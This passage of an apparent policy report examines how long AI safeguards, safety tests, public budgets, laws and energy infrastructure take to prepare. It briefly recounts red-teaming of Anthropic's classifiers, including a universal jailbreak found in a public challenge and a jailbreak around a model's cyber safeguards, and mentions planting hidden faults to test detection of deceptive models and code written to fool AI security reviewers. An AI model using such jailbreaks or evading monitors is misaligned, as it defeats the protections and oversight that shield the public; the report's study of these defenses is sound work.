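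Anthropic responded with classifiers, models that sort text into categories and act as filters around the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers wrote a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss, which would allow, for example, a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example questions and answers for each category, and the researchers had these translated and disguised as an attacker might. They trained two classifiers on the examples, one that reads the user's question and one that reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

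Checking the filters took longer than any one training run. In August 2024, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an unreleased version of its new safeguards. For a later prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power, so the researchers built another version. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests than an unprotected model and needed about 24 percent more computing power. In February 2025, Anthropic put this version online for a week as a public challenge with eight levels. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic activated the safeguards three months later.

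The publicly known work on filters therefore took at least nine months, from the first outside attacks to activation. Anthropic has not said when the research began, so the full effort took between nine and twenty months, or longer if the research began before Anthropic defined the level.

Anthropic met its ASL-3 security standard partly by narrowing it. Eight days before activation, it changed its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Defense against insiders is one of the main goals of RAND's SL3. Meeting RAND's definition would have taken longer than 20 months, though nobody outside the company can say how much longer.

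Anthropic's promise probably also sped up its work. Karnofsky (2026) explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal of such policies was to create "forcing functions" that make developers work urgently on safeguards, and Anthropic thinks its policy had this effect on ASL-3. A company with no published commitment and no model waiting for release might take longer. A competitor starting today might take less time, because Anthropic has published its method.

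Later versions of a safeguard take much less time to prepare than the first. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties on three generations of its biological weapons filters, so it can apparently replace a generation within a few months. For its next weapons threshold, which concerns weapons worse than past catastrophes, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. That will probably take months rather than years. But activating a safeguard does not prove that it works, as shown by the eleven-month gap in the filters that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

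### Tests that take longer to build than they last

A developer needs a test before it can know whether it needs a safeguard. Written questions about biology are quick to produce, while laboratory experiments with volunteers are more convincing but slow.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the clearest example. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI made success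 on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

That range runs from a handicap to a large advantage. Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the sequence, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. A trial big enough to settle the question would need several times as many novices, and more laboratory space and supervision.

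The results appeared in February 2026, eight months after the trial began, and covered models from the middle of 2025. If time horizons grew tenfold a year, the best models could by then do tasks more than four times as long. Time horizons measure software work, so biological skill may have grown more slowly, but a developer still couldn't learn much from the trial about the model it was about to release.

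The dangerous route may also change while researchers are testing the old one. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said that models could do little when his center began testing them three years earlier. By July 2026, they could work with cloud labs, which run experiments on instructions sent over the internet, to design and make a range of potentially concerning products with no human involved. A trial that measures how well novices handle a pipette can't detect that ability. Nevo's team also found that letting models act as agents, taking many steps with tools, revealed abilities that earlier tests had missed. After each such discovery, testers have to redo work they thought they had finished.

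Written tests have a different weakness, because models can surpass experts' scores on them almost immediately. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, of the kind that people normally learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. The test showed at once that models had passed the experts, which was too late to serve as advance warning.

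If a good safety test takes eight months or more to prepare and remains useful for less than that, a developer has to start on the next one before it has results from the current one. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took only eleven weeks, but it relied on data the company already had, which a laboratory experiment with people can't do.

### Research that nobody can order

A builder can give a company a completion date for a shielded room, but nobody can give one for a method that reveals whether a model is deceiving its developers, because nobody knows which steps would produce such a method or whether it is possible.

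Researchers sometimes give dates for when a safety measure will be ready. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years, interpretability would become something like a medical scanner for AI, able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models. He worried that AI was moving too fast to allow that much time, and set Anthropic a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal was based on what Anthropic needed rather than on his forecast, so quoting it alone makes the research sound closer to completion than he thought it was.

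Anthropic has made progress since then and has reported interpretability evidence with each recent release. But its targets for 2026 were much more modest than the 2027 goal. In February 2026, it aimed to learn something useful from interpretability that it could not learn by watching a model's behavior. It was only moderately confident of achieving this, but highly confident in the parts of the plan that did not depend on interpretability. It also warned that the work on a new model might not be finished before release.

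Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team was disappointed by progress toward that goal and thought narrower work on concrete safety problems would be more useful.

It is hard to say how close Anthropic is to its 2027 goal, because checking whether a method finds most problems requires knowing how many there are. Researchers usually test a method by training models with deliberate faults, hiding the faults from the testers, and counting how many the testers find. Anthropic has done less of this than it planned, and its October update gives no detection rate. Even a high rate would be inconclusive, since planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training. "By 2027" could mean anything from four weeks to almost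 thirteen months away, and Anthropic is unlikely to be able to show in that time that it has met the goal.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, is similarly cautious about alignment research as a whole. In June 2026, according to Reed's summary of a podcast interview, he thought superintelligence could arrive in two to three years. He said the companies' plans for aligning it might work, but there was no compelling evidence they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman. He wanted a much broader range of research, and slower development while that research was done.

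Companies can still plan research by hiring people, setting aside computing power and giving outside researchers access to models, all of which have lead times. They can also decide in advance what they will do if the research doesn't produce the result they need. For example, a company whose safety argument depends on a detection method that doesn't exist yet could set a date for testing the method on planted faults, and a minimum detection rate below which it will stop relying on that argument.

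### Whether AI shortens the work

Most of the lead times above date from when people did the work. By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of it, and two results from that autumn suggest that some safety measures will now take much less time.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It had a technical path in mind but warned that progress might be hard to predict. Less than eight months later, it had a system that does in a day or two what took human testers weeks or months. For ASL-3, outside testing took up two months of the schedule, and the prototype cost too much and refused too many requests, so the researchers had to build another and test again. With a two-day test, a company can test many versions in the time it used to take to test one.

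The other result concerns mathematical proofs that software is secure. Such a proof shows that a program cannot fail in a particular way on any input within stated limits, and a computer checks every step. These proofs used to take people years to write. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a small program that controls everything else on a computer. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries and fixed some bugs along the way. Nevo had asked for something close to this in his plan for SL5, which called for verification methods that organizations without specialists could use.

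But the proofs cover only particular properties of fairly small pieces of software, and Nevo noted that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines. The proofs also don't rule out bribed employees or tampered chips.

Faster software work does little to shorten a physical project, as the hypothetical security upgrade from earlier shows. If AI wrote the software ten times as fast and halved the time for design and testing, the 18-month project would still take 15.5 months, because the equipment and installation alone take 13 months.

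If AI also doubles the pace of capability progress, a buffer that used to give 18 months' warning gives only nine. A project that would have finished just in time before AI helped would now finish six and a half months late. To avoid the delay, the company would have to complete the whole upgrade in nine months, which is less time than the supplier needs to deliver the equipment. This concern is not purely hypothetical, since METR estimates a 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic.

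AI will speed up preparation much more for some safety measures than for others. A classifier is almost entirely software, data and testing, so a company might reasonably expect to build the next one in a fraction of the time ASL-3 took. In a laboratory trial, cells grow at the same speed whoever designed the experiment, and volunteers still need time to learn. Some trials may become unnecessary, though. If the concern is a model that runs a cloud lab by itself, testers can give it the task directly instead of recruiting 153 novices. Vetting employees depends on interviews, references and records, and construction has to wait for concrete to cure.

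Where AI does speed up the work, checking the results may become the slowest step. Anthropic's comparison of its jailbreak system with human testers was a fair test of whether the system beats the testers it already had, but weaker evidence that it would find what a hostile government's experts would. Thiergart and colleagues add that attackers could write code designed to fool the AI systems that review code for security, so a company that relies on AI to check its defenses has to defend that AI too.

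Security is harder to prepare because AI also helps attackers. In July 2026, Nevo expected AI to favor attackers over defenders in the near term, because defenders would need time to catch up. He thought that models able to break into an entire business network without a skilled operator might become widely available within a year. RAND defined its levels by the attackers a company must stop, and SL3 has to stop crime syndicates. If AI gives those syndicates abilities that only states have today, a company could finish everything on RAND's 2024 list for SL3 and still not be protected at SL3. Reaching SL3 protection would then take longer than completing the list.

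A company also has to choose to use its AI for safety. The same models that can write proofs and attack filters can design training runs, which bring in revenue sooner. The time savings in the autumn of 2026 were on projects that Anthropic had publicly promised to finish. Measures that no company has promised may get much less help from AI, even where AI could speed them up greatly.

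## How long public budgets and legislation take

Governments test frontier models, write security standards and enforce the laws that make companies follow their frameworks. They need money or legal authority before they can start any of this work. AI may speed up testing and standards writing, but it does little to speed up a vote in Congress. An American official who decides today that her agency needs a bigger AI testing team will get the money in early 2029 through the ordinary budget process.

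### From request to spending in the United States

The US fiscal year starts on October 1. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process Timeline* (2025), except for the last row. That row shows when Congress has finished its work in recent years and is based on Education Week (2026).

| Step | Usual date | Distance from the start of the fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
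| White House budget office sends out guidance; agencies start planning | Spring | 18 months before |
| Agencies submit their requests to the budget office | September | 13 months before |
| Budget office tells agencies what it has approved | Fall or winter | 8 to 13 months before |
| President sends the budget to Congress | First Monday in February | 8 months before |
| Fiscal year starts | October 1 | |
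| Congress passes the full-year budget | February or March | 4 to 5 months after |

A U.S. federal agency waits about a year and a half between its formal budget request and the law that grants the money. The budget office then releases the money in portions, and the agency has to hire people or sign contracts before it pays anyone. The U.S. Department of Education puts the whole cycle for one fiscal year, including audits, at two and a half years or more, so agencies always have three budgets in progress.

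A federal official who decides in December 2026 to seek new funding has just missed the fiscal 2028 budget requests, which agencies normally submitted in September. Her next regular chance is the fiscal 2029 request, due in September 2027. That fiscal year starts in October 2028, and if Congress passes appropriations as late as it has in recent years, the money will arrive in February or March 2029, about a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

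An agency can sometimes get money faster. The President can send Congress a supplemental request after an important event, and members of Congress can add money to a bill still under negotiation. Both depend on someone powerful caring about the agency at the right moment, and a supplemental request usually follows a disaster, which is too late for a safeguard meant to prevent it.

### What stopgap funding does

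When Congress doesn't finish its spending bills by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at last year's funding levels. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the current one became law on September 2, 2026, and lasts until December 11. Congress hasn't finished any of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another extension, into February or March, is the most likely outcome.

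A stopgap does little damage to an agency that does the same work every year, but much more to one that needs to grow or start something new. By default it excludes money for new programs, as Rosenberg (2026) explained in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists a ban on new activities among the standard provisions. If the extension runs to March 31, as the White House has suggested, an agency with an approved increase will have six months left to spend a year's money.

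Congress can make exceptions, called anomalies. In November the White House asked for a long list of them, including $5 billion for missile defense and $70 million for tracking biological threats and infectious diseases. None of the requests Rosenberg singled out was for testing AI models.

If Congress does not pass a stopgap, agencies without funding shut down except for essential work. This happened to much of the government from October 1 to mid-November 2025, and to the Department of Homeland Security from February 14 to April 30, 2026.

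### The US center that tests frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department assesses frontier models. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

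For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, the center's parent agency, including "up to $10,000,000" for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ. That wording sets no minimum, and even the full $10 million would be about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget. The law took effect in January 2026, according to *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*, from Sen. Chris Van Hollen's office. By then, more than a quarter of the fiscal year had passed.

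The stopgap now funds the center. At last year's rate, that comes to about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11.

Some members of Congress want to give the center much more money. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte considered this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. Because an authorization only permits spending, the center would get nothing extra until Congress put the money into an annual spending bill.

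That bill is far from finished. A House subcommittee took it up in April with a total of $77.3 billion for commerce, justice and science, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Senate committee's total is $81.1 billion. Its draft text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is stamped November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

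ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes the center as tiny, with no permanent leader, and says it has stopped publishing its research. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An agency in that position would find it hard to hire specialists quickly even if Congress gave it $100 million tomorrow.

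### Britain's and Europe's longer budgets

The British government sets budgets for several years at once in a spending review. The latest, published in June 2025, fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and their investment budgets until March 2030. The AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to the American center, says its funding is £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American figure. It can offer a researcher a three-year job without facing an imminent lapse in funding.

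Britain's new budgets began in April 2026, 16 months after the Treasury started the spending review in December 2024. That is not especially fast, but the money lasts longer once it is agreed. Funding for the AI Security Institute is less secure than it looks, because the review fixes the budget of the whole science and technology department, and ministers can move money away from the institute. The government also plans another review in 2027, which can reset the last year of the current budgets.

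The European Union sets its long-term budget for seven years at a time. Negotiations on the current budget, which covers 2021 to 2027, lasted from May 2018 to December 2020. The European Commission proposed the AI Act four months after the budget was settled, so the budget contained no money for enforcing it. When the Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it paid for the office out of existing programs. Negotiators are now working on the budget for 2028 to 2034. They have to guess what supervising AI will cost in 2034, though they can revise their guess partway through.

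| Public body | Current funding | Funding runs to |
|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISI) | Up to $10 million a year | December 11, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | March 2029, as part of its department's budget |
| EU AI Office | Share of existing EU programs | December 31, 2027 |

### From proposal to enforcement

A regulator needs a law as well as money, and the EU AI Act shows how long a thorough law can take. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. National governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

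AI changed a great deal while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, the national governments adopted their position, which left most of the detail on general-purpose AI for later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and in June the Parliament added duties for the models behind such products. The final deal imposed the strictest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

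The delay had one benefit. If the EU had finished in 2022, the law would have lacked rules for the systems that now worry regulators most, and the EU would have had to reopen it to add them. But more than five years passed between the proposal and the first enforcement powers over these systems. At a doubling every seven months, the METR time horizon would grow more than 500-fold in that period.

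The Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, were also due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, and the EU has since delayed them.

American states have moved faster, with much shorter laws.

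| Law | Proposed | Became law | Regulators can enforce duties on frontier developers | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Summer 2024 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The 12 months for SB 53 understate how long California took. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 began as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and gained its rules on safety frameworks only in July 2025, after an expert group convened by Newsom had published its advice. California needed 23 months from the first bill, about as long as New York. SB 53 also left out some of what Wiener had wanted, including a duty to be able to shut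 a model down. In a similar compromise, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the changes moved its start to 2027.

### Laws that do not exist yet

The proposals now under discussion would take years to come into force. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill in the next one. If it then moved as fast as SB 53, which went from introduction to signature in under nine months, it would become law around September 2027, and most of its measures would start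 around March 2029.

The government would need the 18 months to hire evaluators and write procedures, and companies would need that time to comply. But a legislature could let some of this work start before the main duties take effect, for example by funding the recruitment of evaluators immediately.

Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on November 23, 2026, for a global framework on AI risks within a year. A year is very short for a treaty, but governments have agreed on one faster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September countries had adopted a convention that requires them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. It came into force in October. They could agree so quickly partly because the convention required very little and had no rules on how to run a reactor safely. The treaty that did, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came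 into force only in 1996. An AI framework agreed by November 2027 would probably be similarly limited, covering shared alerts and common definitions, with harder commitments coming later.

### Acting within hours

Governments can act much faster when they already hold the power they need. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to voluntarily let the government vet new models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which the company had released widely that week, and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) calls this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

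According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Because the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again about two weeks later and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

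Acting this quickly had drawbacks. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, including security staff who used the models to find and fix software flaws. The government and Anthropic also never agreed on the facts. The government was concerned about a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that found minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

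A slower procedure would have made both sides put their evidence in writing. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticized it for having no published criteria. Other developers therefore could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn.

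The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend the law to such access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the letter targeted the models themselves without naming any controlled item they would produce. A court might well have struck the order down, but the two sides settled first.

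Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision by saying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI. CAISI, which has at most $10 million a year, is thus supposed to supply the evidence for withdrawing a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

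In an earlier case, the drawback was a loophole. In August 2022, the Commerce Department used letters of the same kind to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and in October it replaced them with a general rule that limited how fast the chips could exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version just under the limit, and the department did not close the loophole until October 2023. Officials might have foreseen this if they had consulted the industry first, but consultation would also have given Chinese companies months to stock up.

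The government acted within hours in June because Congress had passed the export control law in 2018, so most of the lead time had gone by before anyone needed the power. Because such a power can only stop things, the government can use it to withdraw a model overnight, but not to train evaluators or to develop and test a security standard.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Legislators can write general duties and leave the details to a regulator, which lawyers call delegated rule-making. The EU did this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code in about nine months, finishing in July 2025, two months after the AI Act's deadline. Amending the Act would have taken far longer. But details that officials write quickly are also easier to reverse. The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration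 dropped the rule within months. American agencies have also had less freedom since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

Numerical thresholds go out of date especially fast. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 calculations has the effective compute of one trained with more than six times as many two years earlier. To keep covering equally capable models, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. Developers will push to raise it, because cheaper computing power brings more companies over any fixed threshold.

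The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months. California's threshold is 10^26 calculations. A state department can recommend changes to it once a year, but the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. The European method is faster, but it lets officials decide which companies the strictest rules cover.

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, are meant to keep measures that don't work from becoming entrenched. But renewal can get caught up in unrelated disputes. The US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed during the shutdown in the fall of 2025. It was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists its extension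 among the stopgap bill's provisions. Expiry dates also discourage preparations that take a long time. A company is less likely to order security equipment with a ten-month delivery time to comply with a rule that may be gone in a year.

Standby powers, which a government holds in reserve for emergencies, are the quickest remedy and the easiest to abuse. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used one under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. After the Fable letter, Rozenshtein called for Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process for such interventions, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a similar statute. Standards take time to write, so Congress would have to write them before the next emergency.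 The draft SAFE AI Act includes a power to limit the speed of AI progress.

Congress can also give agencies longer to spend their money. It already does this for some programs, and the Senate's draft spending bill would let the International Trade Administration keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. Similar wording for CAISI would let it sign longer contracts and protect it from the next shutdown. But Congress would lose some of its yearly control over an agency whose work is changing quickly, and it might choose the wrong amount. Obernolte's two figures come to $120 million and $600 million over the six years in his bill.

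A reserve fund would allow for that uncertainty. Congress pays into the Disaster Relief Fund before anyone knows where the next hurricane will land, and FEMA draws on it as soon as the President declares a disaster. An AI safety fund could work the same way, triggered by a test result or a company's announcement that it had crossed a threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and Anthropic's determination in November showed how contested that can be. Reserve money is also tempting to spend on other things, and hiring staff with it would still take months.

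## Lead times in energy and defense procurement

Even an agency with a full reserve fund has to wait if what it needs takes years to make. Electric utilities and armed forces have dealt with this problem for decades. They order early, pay for options and share risk with suppliers, and they have made expensive mistakes both by buying too soon and by buying too little. AI companies already use these methods, though mostly to secure electricity and chips.

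### Waiting to connect to the grid

The owner of a new power plant in the United States must apply to the grid operator to connect it. The operator's engineers work out whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades the owner must pay for. If the two sides agree on terms, they sign an interconnection agreement. Applicants who have not yet finished this process are in the interconnection queue.

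*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual count by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that the typical power plant that started up in 2024 had applied to connect to the grid 55 months earlier. The wait was 36 months for plants that started up in 2015 and 22 months for those in 2008. The figures are rough because the researchers had start dates for only 72 percent of operating plants, but the wait has clearly grown. The American Public Power Association, summarizing the laboratory's July 2026 edition, gives more than five years from application to operation, and well over three years from application to a signed agreement.

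Lead times for power plants were two and a half times as long in 2024 as in 2008, and much of the delay comes from the queue itself. For years a place in the queue cost little, so developers could apply for several sites and keep the best one. At the end of 2024 the queue held 2,290 gigawatts, against about 1,320 for all the power plants in the country. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and 75 percent had dropped out. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

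In 2023 the federal energy regulator told grid operators to study projects in groups and to require larger deposits and proof that developers control their land. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from a company that tracks the queues, reports that waits to connect got shorter in the first half of 2026. Texas, whose grid is mostly outside federal jurisdiction, was already faster. Its operator connects plants before all the grid upgrades are finished and cuts their output when the lines are full.

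Better procedures can shorten lead times only to a limited extent. PJM, the grid operator for an area from New Jersey to Chicago, has a fast track for projects it needs urgently. In October 2026, *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM had approved two battery sites and a gas plant upgrade and expected them to be running by mid-2029, more than two and a half years later.

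PJM also pays power plants in advance to be available in a given future year, and sets the price by auction. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*, three years of maximum prices have brought in almost no new supply. Only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades won a place in the latest auction, down from 774 a year earlier. That auction was for 2028, about two years ahead, and a new plant takes five years, so very few projects in the queue can be operating by then.

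### Equipment and construction

Equipment and construction also cause delays. The waits in the table partly overlap, so a builder who starts everything at once waits less than their sum.

| What a builder needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory chips | 1 to 2 years |
| Data center | 1 to 3 years |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years, sometimes 4 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Direct-current cable | More than 5 years |
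| Grid connection for a new power plant | More than 5 years |
| New high-voltage line | 7 years or more |

Most of these figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives the figures for data centers and power lines, and its *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* gives the one for cables. Those for chips, transformers and turbines come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of a later IEA report. The four-year figure for transformers comes from the consultancy PwC, as cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

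Building a data center can take a third as long as building the power line that feeds it, which is why many AI projects are now looking for electricity instead of land or money.

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are slow to buy because manufacturers build them to order. Power Magazine reports that buyers in a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. Prices for power transformers had risen 77 percent since 2019.

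Gas turbines are scarcer still. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, reported in *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) that it had shipped 3 gigawatts in three months and signed contracts for another 20, bringing its total under contract to 116. At 3 gigawatts a quarter, that would take almost ten years to build. But Jaffe (2026), an energy writer, reported in August that GE Vernova was scheduling deliveries for 2031, well before then, so the company must expect to produce far more each year than it does now. Some of the 116 gigawatts are slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place on the production line before placing a firm order.

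Builders can shorten some of these waits by accepting a smaller upgrade or a more limited connection. According to the IEA, sensors that measure how much current a line can safely carry in that day's weather take one to two years to install and add 20 to 30 percent to its capacity. New wires on existing towers take three to four years and add 50 to 100 percent. Grid operators can also connect customers who agree to cut their use at busy times, which the IEA estimates could make room for 750 to 900 gigawatts of waiting projects worldwide.

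Nuclear plants take the longest. Georgia Power and its partners applied in 2008 for a license to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received it in 2012, and planned to start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. They began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, at more than twice the originally estimated cost. Chinese companies usually build a reactor in about six years, so Vogtle's 15 years reflect the US industry's lack of recent experience as much as the difficulty of building a reactor.

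Construction can be a small part of a project's lead time. Developers proposed the SunZia power line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and spent the next 17 years on permits, route changes and finance. They began building in September 2023, on a schedule of less than three years.

### Contracts that run into the 2030s

AI companies pay a great deal to avoid these delays. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled the finances of data centers in different countries and estimated that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. In their model, it would be worth paying double the usual price for electricity to open a year sooner. With numbers like these, companies sign contracts years before they need the power or the chips. These are some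 of the best known, with the terms that the companies announced or the press reported at signing:

| Buyer and seller | What it covers | Signed | First delivery planned | Runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Constellation | A closed reactor at Three Mile Island | September 2024 | 2028, later 2027 | 20 years after restart |
| Google, Kairos Power | New small reactors, 500 megawatts | October 2024 | 2030 | More reactors through 2035 |
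| Amazon, Talen | Up to 1.9 gigawatts of existing nuclear power | June 2025 | Already flowing in part | 2042 |
| OpenAI, Oracle | Computing power, reportedly $300 billion | 2025 | 2027 | About 2032 |
| OpenAI, Amazon | Computing power, $38 billion | November 2025 | At once | 2032 |

Contract length, shown in the last column, is a poor measure of foresight, because a long contract for an existing reactor mainly keeps competitors away from it. A better measure is the gap between signing and first delivery, which was three to four years for Microsoft and about six for Google. Both companies were acting on expected demand. Microsoft chose a reactor that had run for decades, and even restarting it takes several years.

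Kairos had never built a commercial reactor, and Google could keep its data centers running even if Kairos had no working reactor by 2030. Kauf (2026), of the IEA, distinguishes in her presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* between technology companies' firm power contracts and conditional ones, under which the buyer promises to take the power if the seller produces it. Such a contract helps the developer raise money and costs the buyer little if the technology fails.

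Companies also try to get around the queue. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data center developers in the United States are planning on-site gas-fired power stations, and about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Developers that rely on their own turbines have to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site uses, to cover failures and sudden swings in demand. They also have to find the turbines in a market where orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

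Planning ahead does not guarantee delivery. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will come online, and attributes the shortfall to local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment. Developers who know this have a reason to announce more than they expect to build, so announced capacity is a poor guide to what they have committed to.

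### Pentagon budgeting and the 12-year weapon

The US Department of Defense buys things that take even longer. Its budget system dates from the early 1960s and has four steps. In planning, which starts two or more years before the fiscal year, officials set priorities. In programming, each service turns the priorities into a list of programs with costs, usually by the summer of the year before the budget goes to Congress. In budgeting, the department checks and prices the first year of that list, and the President sends it to Congress in February. In execution, the department spends the money.

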